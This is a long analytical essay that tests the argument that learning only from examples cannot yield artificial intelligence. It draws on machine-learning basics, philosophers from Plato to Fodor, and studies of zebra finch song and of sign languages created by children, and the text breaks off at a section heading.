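# Whether learning only from examples rules out the emergence of new intelligence, and whether any example of artificial intelligence exists

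## The argument, its premises and how machines learn from examples

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which engineers give a program examples of a task, instead of writing out the rules, and let it adjust itself until it performs well. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence comes from this method, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learned to write by predicting text that people had written. A recurring argument is that learning cannot produce artificial intelligence, however much data and computing power engineers use. It has three premises: machines learn only from examples, nothing can learn a kind of intelligence of which it has no examples, and there are no examples of artificial intelligence because nobody has built one.

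Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in this form, but its parts are common, and people who accept one part often reject another. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines artificial intelligence as "a non-human program or model that can solve sophisticated tasks", and a program that translates text already meets that definition. People who deny that any example exists usually use the term in a more demanding sense, to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human mental ability. Whether AGI exists yet is itself disputed.

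Mind Matters' *AI Large Language Models*, an article on a news site that defends human exceptionalism, gives the bluntest version of the claim that AI only reproduces what it has seen, concluding that AI "can only borrow." The article reports a podcast conversation between Robert Marks and Eric Holloway. Marks compares a chatbot to a mountain on which people can stand to see further, but denies that the machine can make the mountain any higher. Holloway cites model collapse, the decline in quality when engineers train models on the output of other models, as strong evidence that machines will never be truly creative.

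Herbert Roitblat makes a more careful case in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025). He argues that language models can handle so many different problems because people have found ways to turn each one into the problem of paraphrasing training text. In his view, a model can solve a problem if that text contains a pattern to paraphrase, and cannot otherwise.

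In late 2023, the journalist Timothy B. Lee predicted in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI, that AI systems would "plateau around human-level performance" on many tasks because they would have reached the limits of what humans know.

Some of the argument's appeal comes from the belief that the machine stores answers. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when it answers a question. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), which reanalyses the survey data, 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database and another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% correctly chose that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%. If chatbots were databases, the argument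 would hardly need defending, because a database can return only what was put into it.

### How a machine learns from labelled photographs

Suppose an engineer wants a program that tells cats from dogs, and has 1,200 photographs, each labeled "cat" or "dog". Each photograph with its label is one example. The computer stores it as a row of numbers, which give the brightness of each pixel, followed by the label. Google likewise defines an example as one row of features "and possibly a label". The label is missing when the finished program is given a new picture and has to predict the label itself.

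The model is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, called weights. A photograph goes in, and a number between 0 and 1 comes out, which the engineer reads as "dog" above some threshold and "cat" below it. The weights start at random values, so the first answers are worthless. In each round of training, the computer takes a small batch of, say, 50 photographs, runs each through the formula, and measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, a distance called the loss. It then works backwards through the formula to find which way to nudge each weight to reduce the loss, and adjusts the weights accordingly. If the engineer trains on 1,000 of the photographs, twenty rounds cover all of them once, and the whole pass is usually repeated many times.

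When training ends, the weights are what remains. The engineer could delete every photograph and the program would work as before. (Large models do memorise some of their data, word for word in places, so the database picture is not pure invention.)

How well has the program learned? One measure is the training error, the share of the training photographs that the finished model gets wrong:

training error = mistakes on the training photographs ÷ number of training photographs

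A low training error shows very little by itself. A program could bring it to zero by storing all 1,000 photographs with their labels and answering "cat" for any photograph it had not stored. If half the new photographs showed dogs, that program would be wrong half the time. This is why the engineer kept the other 200 photographs out of training. The model's mistakes on those 200 give the error on a held-out test. If the model does almost as well on them as on the training photographs, it generalises, meaning that it does well on cases it was not trained on. If it does much worse, it has overfitted by learning accidental features of the training photographs.

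The held-out test estimates the chance of a mistake on a new photograph only if that photograph is drawn from the same distribution as the engineer's collection. This training distribution consists of every photograph that could have ended up in the collection, each with its probability of turning up: a tabby on a sofa is likely, a wet greyhound at night much less so. The 1,000 photographs and the 200 are both draws from it. Ten mistakes in 200 put the chance of a mistake on one more draw at about 5%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. This estimate does not apply to pencil sketches of cats or X-rays of dogs if the collection would never have included any, and such cases are called out of distribution.

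Even this toy program labels 200 photographs that were not among its examples, so the slogan "it only reproduces what it has seen" is false of it. A sceptic who knows how the test works must therefore mean that the machine cannot go beyond the *kinds* of thing its examples show. The toy case cannot settle how far a learner can go, which depends partly on its inductive bias (whatever makes it prefer one rule to another when both fit the examples).

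Roitblat points out that once someone publishes a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with known answers), it is likely to end up in the training data of later language models. The questions are then no longer held out, and a high score may reflect memory. This warning is sound and applies to high scores in general, but it does not show that any particular score came from memory.

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict each piece of an enormous body of text from the pieces before it. People don't have to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the piece that actually comes next.

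Many systems are also trained by reinforcement learning, which *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) defines as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. The system makes an attempt, receives a reward that depends on the result, and becomes more likely to do what earned a high reward. The reward can come from a person's opinion of the attempt or from a fact about the world, such as whether the system won a game or whether a checking program accepted its proof.

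### The argument in numbered lines

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. First premise: machines learn only from examples.
2. Second premise: a learner cannot acquire a kind of intelligence of which it has no examples.
3. Third premise: no example of artificial intelligence exists.
4. Conclusion: no machine can acquire artificial intelligence by learning.

The conclusion follows if "example" means the same thing in every line. If the kind of intelligence in line 2 is artificial intelligence, line 3 implies that no learner has examples of it, so no learner can acquire it.

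That step does not use line 1, which is there to support line 2. If examples are a machine's only source, then a machine without examples has nothing to learn from. Showing that machines have another source to learn from would therefore weaken the argument even without a counterexample to line 2, because it would remove the main reason for believing line 2.

The conclusion concerns only learning, and leaves open that programmers might write an artificial intelligence by hand, rule by rule. But if the argument works today, it will still work in a hundred years, because learning could never produce the first artificial intelligence for later machines to learn from.

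### Two meanings of "example"

The argument mistakenly uses "example" in two senses. In line 1 it means an item of training data, such as a labelled photograph, a sentence or a recorded chess game, but in line 3 it means an existing artificial system.

Engineers can train a chess program on recorded games. The records consist of moves, so none of the program's training examples is itself a chess program. Similarly, the engineer with the photographs produced a machine that recognises cats by showing it a thousand pictures of animals, none of which showed such a machine.

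Line 2 can be read either way, which is probably why the argument seems convincing. A reader accepts it with training items in mind, since a program that has seen no dogs will not recognise dogs, and then applies it to specimens. Logicians call this equivocation. The word "artificial" adds to the confusion. It means that people made the system, so a system does not have to learn to be artificial from its data. Only "intelligence" names something that a system might or might not get from examples.

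Roitblat lists seventeen things that people supply when a language model solves a problem, including the training data, the number and types of layers in the network, the way words become numbers, the training task, the choice of problems and the prompt. He credits the machine with only one contribution, the adjustment of its weights. He calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt" and holds that no model can be generally intelligent until it can create its own representations and evaluations. This is a serious objection to calling today's models generally intelligent, but it weakens the numbered argument. If the design of the network and the choice of training task shape what a machine learns, then what it can do does not come from examples alone.

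Someone who wants to save the argument has to pick one meaning and keep it.

Suppose "example" means a specimen throughout. Line 2 then requires the training data to contain instances of the kind of system the engineers want to build. If so, nobody could have trained the first program to recognise a cat, the first to translate by learning from translated texts, or the first to read a radiograph, because no earlier learned program of that kind existed to serve as data. Engineers have trained all of these. If line 2 is true of all learners, it also applies to people. Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI and the brain, remarks in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that humans invented language, mathematics and science "without angels dropping new training data from the heavens". He uses the point to say what good learning algorithms can do, but it also shows that people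 could not have made these inventions if first instances were impossible.

The cat recogniser is a counterexample even if the rule is restricted to machines, and a defender who restricts it that way would also have to explain why machines differ.

If "example" means a training item throughout, the data need only contain intelligent behaviour, and line 2 becomes much more plausible. But line 3 then means that no training item shows intelligent behaviour, which is false. Pretraining uses a great deal of human writing, which is full of proofs, diagnoses, legal arguments, jokes and fixes for broken computer code. The original line 3 may still be true, in the sense that nobody has yet built an artificial general intelligence, but it no longer matters to the argument, because training data can contain intelligent behaviour whether or not such a machine exists.

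A reasonable reply is that text records the results of thinking but leaves out most of the thinking, so human writing may contain only traces of intelligence and no examples of it. Chess records also list the moves without the hours of calculation behind them, yet programs learn to play from them. What a learner can recover from traces depends on the traces and the learner, so it takes experiments to find out. The fact that text is only a trace does not settle the question either way.

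### What survives

A better argument remains once the shift in meaning is gone. It keeps "example" for training items and asks what human data lack:

- A learner cannot reach a level of performance, or acquire a kind of ability, that none of its examples shows.
- Data that humans produce contain no examples of performance above the human level, or of a kind of ability that humans do not show.
- So a machine that learns from such data will neither rise above the human level nor acquire an ability of a new kind.

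This is the strongest version of the argument, and it avoids the equivocation, but its conclusion is weaker. It allows for a machine with all the intellectual abilities of a capable person, which many would call artificial intelligence. It also applies only as long as the data come from humans. When Lee wrote in 2023, the chess program Stockfish had a rating of 3545, while Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, had a rating of 2839. Records of Stockfish's games are examples of play above the human level, and anyone can train a machine on them.

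Lee argues for a ceiling using the example of a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks. Another 180 textbooks would not give her a superhuman understanding of physics, he argues, because they would contain very little that she doesn't already know. The comparison is fair for a single subject, but it fits less well a model that has read the textbooks of every subject, which no student has. Whether a model that learns from many people can outperform each of them needs separate treatment. Understanding AI does not present the plateau as permanent. Lee sees no "special sauce" in humans and thinks it entirely possible that AI systems will eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks. He expects the stage after reading to be slow, since it involves trial and error in the physical world, as when Edison went through 1,600 materials for a light-bulb filament.

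David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, are optimistic about AI but reach nearly the same conclusion. They argue that imitating humans is enough for competence but by itself "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important areas, because existing human data does not contain new theorems and scientific breakthroughs. They imagine an agent trained on the human thought of its day. It might have explained a physical problem by spirits five thousand years ago, by God a thousand years ago, and by Newton's mechanics three hundred years ago. To get from each stage to the next, it would have had to make hypotheses and test them against the world.

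So Silver and Sutton accept something close to the second premise, qualified by "likely", and reject the first. Their remedy is for the machine to generate data through its own attempts. They cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program for mathematics, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by humans and then generated a hundred million more using a program that checks proofs. Lee, Silver and Sutton agree that new knowledge comes from interaction with something that can prove you wrong, but Lee disagrees with the other two about how fast a machine can do it. A computer can check a proof quickly, whereas testing a filament means waiting while it burns, so each side may be right about a different field.

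Claims that models lack a whole kind of ability are harder to make precise. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *Position: LLMs can't jump* (2026) that a language model could plausibly prove theorems from given premises but lacks a mechanism for abduction, the invention of a new hypothesis to explain something. His case study is general relativity, which Einstein developed with very little observational data to compress into a rule. Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of abduction and suggests using models that simulate the physical world to overcome this limit.

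Byrnes thinks that a language model cannot learn by imitation to do continual learning, the way a person changes over twenty years in a profession by acquiring new concepts and building further ones on them. Byrnes imagines a program that learns the video game Breakout by reinforcement over a million steps, progressing from random moves to skilled play. A second program, built like a language model, is trained to predict the first one's moves throughout this process, and then its weights are fixed. Byrnes thinks the second program could not reproduce the learning, including improvement beyond what was in its training data, because the first improved by changing its weights millions of times and the second would have to imitate this without changing its own. By the same reasoning, Byrnes argues, a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying a branch of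 mathematics, but cannot imitate the growth in between in a way that would carry over to years spent building an entirely new field.

Some readers objected that a language model can write notes to itself and build on them. Byrnes answered that an unchanged model would find the notes as unintelligible as a textbook in a field it had not been trained on. To test this, Byrnes proposed training a model on data with all linear algebra removed and then giving it textbooks on the subject. Byrnes predicted that the model could not extend linear algebra from those textbooks, but nobody had run the experiment.

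Byrnes's case is not an instance of the second premise, because the watching program has a million steps of examples of learning and, by Byrnes's account, still fails. Byrnes adds that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would succeed on the same data, so the obstacle lies in what the learner can represent, and a different learner might not have it. Byrnes therefore warns readers against concluding that language models cannot scale to superintelligence. At least one human has made the jump Zahavy describes, and neither author names an ability that humans lack altogether. Silver and Sutton come closer when they suggest that there must be more efficient ways of thinking than human language, and report that AlphaProof learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

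Most of the remaining questions concern the second premise, that a kind of intelligence cannot be learned without examples of it. This premise reflects an old principle that nothing new can come from what does not contain it. Some of its defenders look for a mathematical proof that generalisation must stop at the edge of the examples, and experimenters have tested it directly by removing rules and combinations from the training data. In its strongest version, the premise covers both kinds of intelligence and levels of performance. The claim about levels depends on whether an imitator can outperform those it imitates, and the claim about kinds depends on what counts as new and what AI systems have discovered. The first premise depends on how engineers train today's systems, especially on their use of reinforcement learning. The third depends on what people mean by artificial intelligence and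 whether any existing machine fits that description. A final question concerns the conclusion, and asks whether the argument is a reason not to worry about AI. The difference between the original and the strongest version matters a good deal here, since a machine can do harm without being above the human level at anything.

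## Whether something new can come from what does not contain it

The second premise is that a learner cannot acquire a kind of intelligence of which it has no examples. People who find this obvious usually rely on a much broader principle, that nothing can come out of a thing unless it was already in it. Philosophers have defended versions of this principle for over two thousand years. The versions disagree about what "in it" means, and most locate the limit in something other than the examples.

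### Descartes' causal principle

Descartes needed the principle for a proof that God exists. In the Third Meditation (1641), he holds that the "efficient and total cause" must have at least as much reality as its effect. For Descartes, reality comes in grades. God, an infinite substance, has the most. Finite substances, such as stones and minds, have less, and modes, which are properties such as a stone's shape, have the least. A cause contains its effect "formally" if it has the same feature, as a fire has the heat it gives to a pan. It contains the effect "eminently" if it has something of a higher grade that can produce that feature. Descartes then finds in himself the idea of an infinite being, argues that a finite mind could not have produced an idea with that content, and concludes that an infinite being must have put it there.

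Taken at its word, the rule gives the second premise no support. A trained machine is a finite thing, and its intelligence, if it has any, is a property of that thing. So its causes need only be finite things too, and computers, texts and engineers all qualify. The scale has no separate grades for the intelligence of a chess program, a person and something cleverer than a person. The rule also concerns the total cause, and the training examples are only one part of that. (Descartes did deny that a machine could reason, but on other grounds. In the *Discourse on the Method* he argues that a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for every kind of action, whereas reason serves for all of them.)

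Critics attacked the rule at once. Hobbes asked whether one thing can be more real than another. The theologians and philosophers whose objections Marin Mersenne collected pointed to flies and plants, which most people then believed could arise from lifeless sun, rain and earth. Descartes answered that animals without reason have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, and that if they do have one, sun, rain and earth are not the whole cause. This answer lets him say, whenever an effect seems to exceed its cause, that we have not yet found the whole cause. If he can always say this, no observation could count against the rule, and we cannot use it to determine in advance what a particular cause is unable to do.

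Pierre Gassendi thought that the maxim applies to materials but not to makers. A house contains the bricks that went into it, but the architect who causes the house need not resemble it. A century later, Hume made a more radical objection in the *Treatise of Human Nature*. He argued that reason alone cannot tell us what a given cause will produce, and that before experience "any thing may produce any thing". On Hume's view, the second premise could still be true, but we would have to observe learners to establish it.

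### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. She also suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the rules of harmony in a form it could work with. Her claim therefore leaves room for the engine to produce a piece nobody had heard before, but only by carrying out a procedure that people already know how to state.

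Alan Turing answered this objection in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He argued that human originality may be no different, since nobody can be certain that their original work did not grow from what they were taught. He also said that machines surprised him all the time. A critic could credit that surprise to a creative act in Turing's own mind rather than to the machine, but Turing replied that finding anything surprising takes the same creative act, whether the surprise comes from a person, a book or a machine. He blamed the objection on a mistake to which philosophers and mathematicians are prone, supposing that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once, although working them out can be most of the labour.

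The answer that bears most on learning comes later in the paper, in a passage that *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) quotes at length. Turing concedes that most machines respond to an idea as a piano string responds to a hammer, with a sound that dies away. He then compares minds to an atomic pile. Below a critical size, a neutron entering the pile causes a small disturbance that fades, but above that size the disturbance keeps growing. Turing asks whether machines have anything similar. The simile gives no evidence that they have a critical size, and Turing admitted that such passages were "recitations tending to produce belief".

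Turing also accepted part of what Lovelace said. In a 1951 text that Gonçalves reproduces, Turing warns that a teacher could arrange a machine's experiences so that it builds itself into "a previously intended form". He calls this cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. A learning machine counts as a reply to Lovelace only if its teachers had not already worked out the result.

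The engineer with the labelled photographs passes this test. Nobody can write down the rules by which people tell cats from dogs, so the engineer doesn't know how to order a machine to follow them, but does know how to order a training procedure. Lovelace's limit depends on what programmers can spell out, whereas the second premise is about what the examples show, so someone could accept either one and reject the other. Turing's replies don't refute the weaker claim that everything a machine does derives from instructions and data that people or the world supplied. That claim is true, but it doesn't limit what can be derived.

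### The learning paradox

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for a thing without knowing what it is, or recognize it if they find it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma: nobody needs to inquire into what they already know, and nobody can inquire into what they do not know. He answers that learning is recollection, and tries to show it by questioning a slave boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy first says four feet, which would give an area of 16 square feet instead of 8, and then three, which would give 9. He eventually agrees that the diagonal of the first square is the side they want. Socrates concludes that the knowledge was already in the boy, since he has only asked him questions, though readers have long objected that the questions were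 leading.

The usual modern reply, which doesn't rely on recollection, is that a person can know enough about a thing to recognise it without yet having it. The boy did not know the length of the side, but he knew that the square had to have an area of eight, which was enough to show him that his first two answers were wrong. A learner with a test for success can therefore look for something it has no example of.

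In *Complexity and intelligence*, the physicist Parisi thinks that Plato was nearly right about learning from examples. N on-off switches have 2^N settings, so there are 2^(2^N) possible rules that give a yes or a no for every setting. With ten switches that is 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. A machine with M adjustable yes-or-no parameters can follow at most 2^M of these rules, so a hundred parameters allow at most about 10^30, a tiny share. Parisi concludes that learning from examples means selecting one rule from the set that the machine's architecture allows. This limit is real, but it is set by the architecture, and the allowed set can easily include rules that nobody has demonstrated or thought of.

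Jerry Fodor drew a stronger conclusion in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He held that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and checking that hypothesis against examples. Suppose someone invents a word for things that are either green or square. To learn it, a pupil must at some point consider the hypothesis that the word applies to whatever is green or square, which requires already being able to think "green or square". Fodor concluded that nobody can learn a concept they cannot already express, so learning never widens the range of what a mind can think. He inferred that all concepts not built from simpler ones are innate. He was willing to include a surprising number of everyday concepts among these, and critics have for decades ridiculed the implication that even the concept of a carburettor is innate.

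Some critics think the limit is minor, because Fodor allows a learner to combine the concepts it already has. A programming language can combine a handful of basic operations to express every rule that any computer could follow, given enough memory. Susan Carey challenges the argument more directly in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). Young children can recite "one, two, three, four" before they know what most of the words mean. Carey argues that they use the list as a set of placeholders and fill in the meanings later, when they notice that each next word goes with one more thing, and that this gives them concepts they could not express before. Fodor's defenders answer that a child who notices this must already be able to think "one more". A third reply is that learning need not involve hypotheses. When a network adjusts its weights, it does not state a rule and then check it. Fodor accepted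 that people might acquire concepts in some such way, for instance when an experience triggers them, but he would not call it learning. This dispute over the word does not affect the second premise, which depends on whether the machine ends up with the ability.

Even if Fodor is right about all of it, his argument does not support the second premise. In his account, the learner supplies the hypothesis and the examples only confirm it, so a learner with a rich enough starting repertoire could arrive at something that none of its examples shows. If anything, the argument casts doubt on the first premise, because it implies that examples are never a learner's only source.

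### Natural selection had no example to work from

Human intelligence came from something that did not contain it. Early life on Earth had no minds. Organisms passed on their traits with small random changes, and some variants left more offspring than others. Over several billion years, this process produced human intelligence without any example of it to copy.

Someone who accepts Descartes' form of the principle can say that the total cause, including the laws of physics and the whole environment, must have contained intelligence in some way. But then "contained" means only "was able to produce", and in that sense a computer and a large amount of text might contain artificial intelligence too.

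A better objection is that natural selection does not learn from examples. A variant spreads if it works, whatever it resembles. This objection is correct. Selection refutes the broad principle that nothing new can come from what lacks it, but it does not refute the second premise, which concerns learners that have only examples to go on. However, the broad principle made the second premise look self-evident, and without it the premise needs evidence about how such learners behave.

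The objection also makes the argument depend more on its first premise, since reinforcement learning, like evolution, rewards results. In 1950, Turing compared the initial structure of a machine built to learn like a child to hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped that an experimenter would work faster than evolution. Speed matters because evolution shows that intelligence can arise from what lacks it, but we can infer very little from it about the time and resources needed.

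The AI researcher François Chollet argued for something like the second premise in a 2017 essay. He wrote that feral children, who grow up outside human culture, do not develop human intelligence and cannot acquire language when they return. If so, people need examples of human intelligence to become intelligent. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, responds by comparing this to sight. The part of the brain that handles vision does not develop well without visual input, but it doesn't follow that the input carries the instructions for seeing. Evolution can build an organ that relies on something that has always been present in a species' surroundings.

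Like Byrnes, MIRI points out that humanity had no outside teacher and describes civilisation as having taught itself "by a certain sort of self-play". The comparison is loose because a program that plays against itself has a fixed rule for who wins, which history lacks.

### Finches that improved on their tutors

Selection is a poor match for a learner that copies, so animals that copy are a better comparison. Young male zebra finches learn their song by imitating adult males. A male that hears no song while growing up still sings, but with an irregular rhythm and syllables that are too long, monotonous or stuttered. In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, Fehér, Wang and colleagues (2009) tested what happens when such birds become the teachers.

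Mothers reared the isolates until day 29, and from day 30 each isolate lived alone. The researchers then put 13 young males, one at a time, in soundproof chambers with an isolate as the only tutor, so every pupil heard only abnormal song. The pupils imitated what they heard and generally did not invent syllables. They reproduced syllables shorter than 230 milliseconds accurately but shortened the longer ones. One pupil cut a syllable from 367 milliseconds to 243. Where one syllable dominated the tutor's song, the pupils reduced its share to between 20% and 30%. Ten of the 13 ended up closer to normal song than their tutors on all three timescales measured, and 12 did on at least one.

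Four of these pupils then tutored a second generation, and so on for two to five generations. The researchers gave each song a score on the axis that best summarised the differences among the birds, and the averages moved like this:

| Measure | Isolated birds | First pupils | Later pupils | Normal song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the sound | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | −0.4 |
| How long each sound lasts | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.3 |
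| Rhythm | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | −2 |

The change was incomplete. The later pupils, only eight birds, were statistically indistinguishable from normal birds in the quality of their sounds, but still differed in duration and were far from normal in rhythm. The researchers also founded a small colony with one isolate male and three females. Its song changed in the same direction, although they could judge that only by eye.

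Fehér and colleagues describe the process with a simple equation. If P(n) is the song of generation n, then

P(n+1) = G(n+1) + c₀P(n) + E₀(n+1)

where G is what the pupil's genes contribute, E₀ is what comes from the rest of its surroundings, and c₀ is how much of the tutor's song carries over. If c₀ were exactly 1, copying would be unbiased and errors would pile up, so that song would wander without limit. If c₀ is below 1, every generation drifts back towards a resting point. Writing b for the average of G + E₀, that point is b/(1 − c₀), and the founder's song does not appear in it. Only a fraction c₀ of the founder's distance from it is left after each generation, so with c₀ at one half, an eighth would remain after three. In this model the examples decide where a lineage starts, and the learners decide where it ends.

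That account slightly simplifies what real birds do. *Cultural evolution of birdsong in the laboratory*, a thesis, reports that zebra finch colonies whose founders had learned different songs stayed different over time, and that each continued to resemble its original model. So the learners' biases seem to limit song to a normal range, within which the examples still matter. Other studies support the main result. In *Zebra finches go wild! Experimental cultural evolution of birdsong*, Diez and MacDougall-Shackleton (2020) bred new lineages and found that many features of isolate song converged on normal song within two generations, though lineages that began with the song of another species took longer. When experimenters tutored finches on syllables in random order, the birds settled on sequences similar to those of wild birds, according to Neuroscience News' *Do Birdsong and Human Speech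 Share Biological Roots?* (2017).

### Children who sign better than their parents

Something similar happens with human language. Simon, a deaf American boy, learned American Sign Language (ASL) only from his deaf parents, who had both learned it after age 15 and made the errors typical of late learners. Singleton and Newport (2004), in *When learners surpass their models*, tested Simon at age seven on the parts that make up ASL verbs, and compared him with his parents and with eight children whose parents were native signers. According to Newport (2016), *Statistical language learning*, his parents got these parts right about 70–75% of the time, and Simon almost 90%. On most of the parts, he did as well as the children of native signers.

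One of Simon's mistakes suggests that he wasn't picking up ASL from somebody else. His parents usually used a wrong handshape for vehicles, and Simon used the wrong one consistently, as Hudson Kam and Newport (2009) point out in *Getting it right by getting it wrong*. This also shows how he did so well. He turned whichever form his parents used most into a rule, which gave the correct result wherever that form was correct. His examples contained every form he used, but not the consistency that made him a better signer than his parents.

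Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, studied this under controlled conditions by teaching people small invented languages. The languages were regular except for a short word, something like "the", that followed nouns only some of the time, with no pattern. In the first experiment, 40 adults heard the word after 45%, 60%, 75% or 100% of nouns, depending on their group, and on average used it at about the rate they had heard. The second experiment compared adults with children of about six, using a simpler language. Of the seven children who heard the word after 60% of nouns, five became systematic, but four of those five did so by dropping the word altogether, so a regular language was not necessarily richer. The samples were also small, and the difference between the children and the four adults who heard the same input was significant only when the researchers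 added the adults from the first experiment.

Later results show the difference between adults and children more clearly. Newport reports that when one nonsense word followed nouns 67% of the time and another 33%, adults reproduced the split almost exactly, while children used the more common word about 90% of the time. Adults also regularise, but apparently only when the inconsistency is very complicated.

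In the cases so far, the learner exaggerates a pattern that was already the most common one. Another experiment in Newport's review comes closer to showing learners add something. Children aged six and seven learned either a language that usually put adjectives and numerals on the same side of the noun, as most of the world's languages do, or one that usually put them on opposite sides. Whichever language they had heard, 85% of the children came to prefer the same-side order. Many of those who had heard mostly the opposite-side order must therefore have gone against most of their examples. But the children already spoke a language. If it was English, they had heard "three cups" and "red cups" all their lives, and may have carried that order over.

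### A new language in Nicaragua

Before the 1970s deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. Then a school in Managua brought them together. *Children Creating Language* (Senghas and Coppola, 2001) reports that this school and a vocational school had more than 400 deaf students between them by 1983, though later accounts give lower numbers. The teachers taught lip-reading and spoken Spanish, without much success. The children, none of whom knew a deaf adult who signed, gestured to each other on the buses and in the school grounds, and within a few years they had the beginnings of a sign language.

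Senghas and Coppola studied one grammatical device in this language. A signer can make a sign in front of the chest or shift it to one side, and two signs on the same side can refer to the same person. If "see" and "pay" are both signed to the left, the same man was seen and paid. Spoken Spanish has no such device, so the children could not have learned it from their teachers. The researchers showed a two-minute cartoon to 24 signers, who each retold it to a deaf friend. Thirteen had joined the community by 1983, and their signing was the model for the 11 who joined later.

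The second group used the device more than the group they had learned from, at 0.88 times per verb against 0.63. Other uses of shifted signs were about as common in both groups (0.40 and 0.48), so the second group was not shifting signs more in general. The increase came entirely from people who had joined by the age of ten, while those who joined later signed like their predecessors. The numbers are rough because each of these age comparisons had only eight people, but signers with fewer years of exposure had the more systematic grammar, which is the reverse of what imitation alone would produce.

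Senghas, Kita and Ozyurek (2004) make the same point with a different feature in *Children creating core properties of language*. Hearing people who describe something wobbling down a hill tend to show the wobble and the descent in a single gesture, and so did the first signers. Later groups used two signs in sequence, one for the manner and one for the path. The study found that the children combined such elements according to principles that do not appear in the gestures of the hearing people around them.

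Deaf children who grow up without a sign language invent gestures and put them in a regular order that their mothers' gestures lack, but Senghas and Coppola knew of no individual who had created a full language from nothing. Creating one took successive groups of children, each building on what the previous group had developed, much as the finches needed several generations.

### Whether the structure was already in the genes

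In all these cases the learner adds structure to what it copies. An obvious objection is that this structure was already in the genes, and the objection is strong for the finches. The isolates descended from birds that sang normally, and their pupils' songs moved towards that ancestral song rather than some other. Fehér and colleagues themselves describe song culture as partly genetically encoded in the founders.

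Still, the genes do not hold the song in the way a recording would. A finch raised in isolation has the same kind of genes as any other finch but sings abnormally all his life. The pupils seem to bring more modest biases, such as a tendency to shorten long syllables and to repeat one syllable less. Fehér (2016), in the review *Atypical birdsong and artificial languages*, notes that these biases may not be specific to song and may reflect limits of memory, perception or the body. The review also describes finches that heard only their own developing song, played back after a short delay, and still developed features of normal song.

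Mandelshtam and Komarova built a mathematical model of a learner with an inconsistent source and fitted it to Simon's results. The model outperforms its source without any built-in expectations about what patterns a language will have. This doesn't prove that Simon learned this way, but it shows that a child could surpass his parents without inherited knowledge of grammar.

The reply also conflicts with the second premise, under which a learner cannot acquire what its examples lack. Genes are not examples, so if a finch reaches normal song because of its genes, it has acquired something its examples lacked. The counterpart of genes in a machine is its design, so a defender could claim instead that engineers would have to put the missing intelligence into the design by hand. That is close to Lovelace's position, and to Roitblat's complaint about how much people supply. But a tendency to shorten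 long syllables is not a song, and someone could build it into a bird without knowing how to sing. The principle does not determine how much a designer has to supply.

I think the defender's best point is that every learner here ended up with something its species already had. The finches sang finch song. Simon signed ASL, and the Nicaraguan children arrived at a device that researchers have found in every sign language they have studied. These cases show learners becoming more regular than their examples, and in Nicaragua building grammar that their examples barely had, but none shows a learner acquiring a kind of intelligence new to the world. Our examples of that come from natural selection and the history of human invention, and neither works by copying alone, since both also eliminate what fails.

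So a narrow form of the second premise still holds. A learner that only copies, and whose own make-up adds nothing relevant, will not acquire a new kind of intelligence. Applying this to a machine would require showing that nothing in its design adds what the examples leave out.

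## Whether generalisation beyond the examples can be ruled out by proof

Examples alone never determine the answer for a case outside them, so every machine that learns also relies on something in its design. Suppose a lamp has three switches, which have eight possible settings between them, and someone has tried every setting except all three down. The lamp stayed off with no switches down or only one, and lit with any two down. It might light whenever at least two switches are down, or only when exactly two are. Both rules fit all seven observations but give different answers for the eighth setting.

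More data doesn't determine the rule unless it covers every case. Three switches have eight settings, so there are 256 possible yes-or-no rules. Each observation of a new setting eliminates half of the remaining rules, so two are left after seven observations, and they disagree about the eighth setting. If k settings are untried, 2^k rules still fit.

Hume argued in the *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that no number of past cases logically implies anything about the next one. We cannot justify the inference by adding that nature is uniform, so the future will resemble the past, because our only evidence for uniformity is that it has held so far. Relying on that evidence already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

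The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, are mathematical results related to Hume's problem. They show that if all the rules that fit the examples are equally likely, every learner is right on exactly half of the untried cases on average. In the lamp example, predicting either "on" or "off" for the eighth setting is right under one rule and wrong under the other.

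The argument that nothing generalises depends on counting every rule equally. Almost all of those rules are noise, with no description much shorter than a full list of their answers. A learner only has to do well in our world, not in every conceivable one. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues, alluding to Hume, that whether automatic learning works is a contingent fact about the universe. Showing that it can't work therefore requires evidence about our universe.

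### How a learner fills the gap

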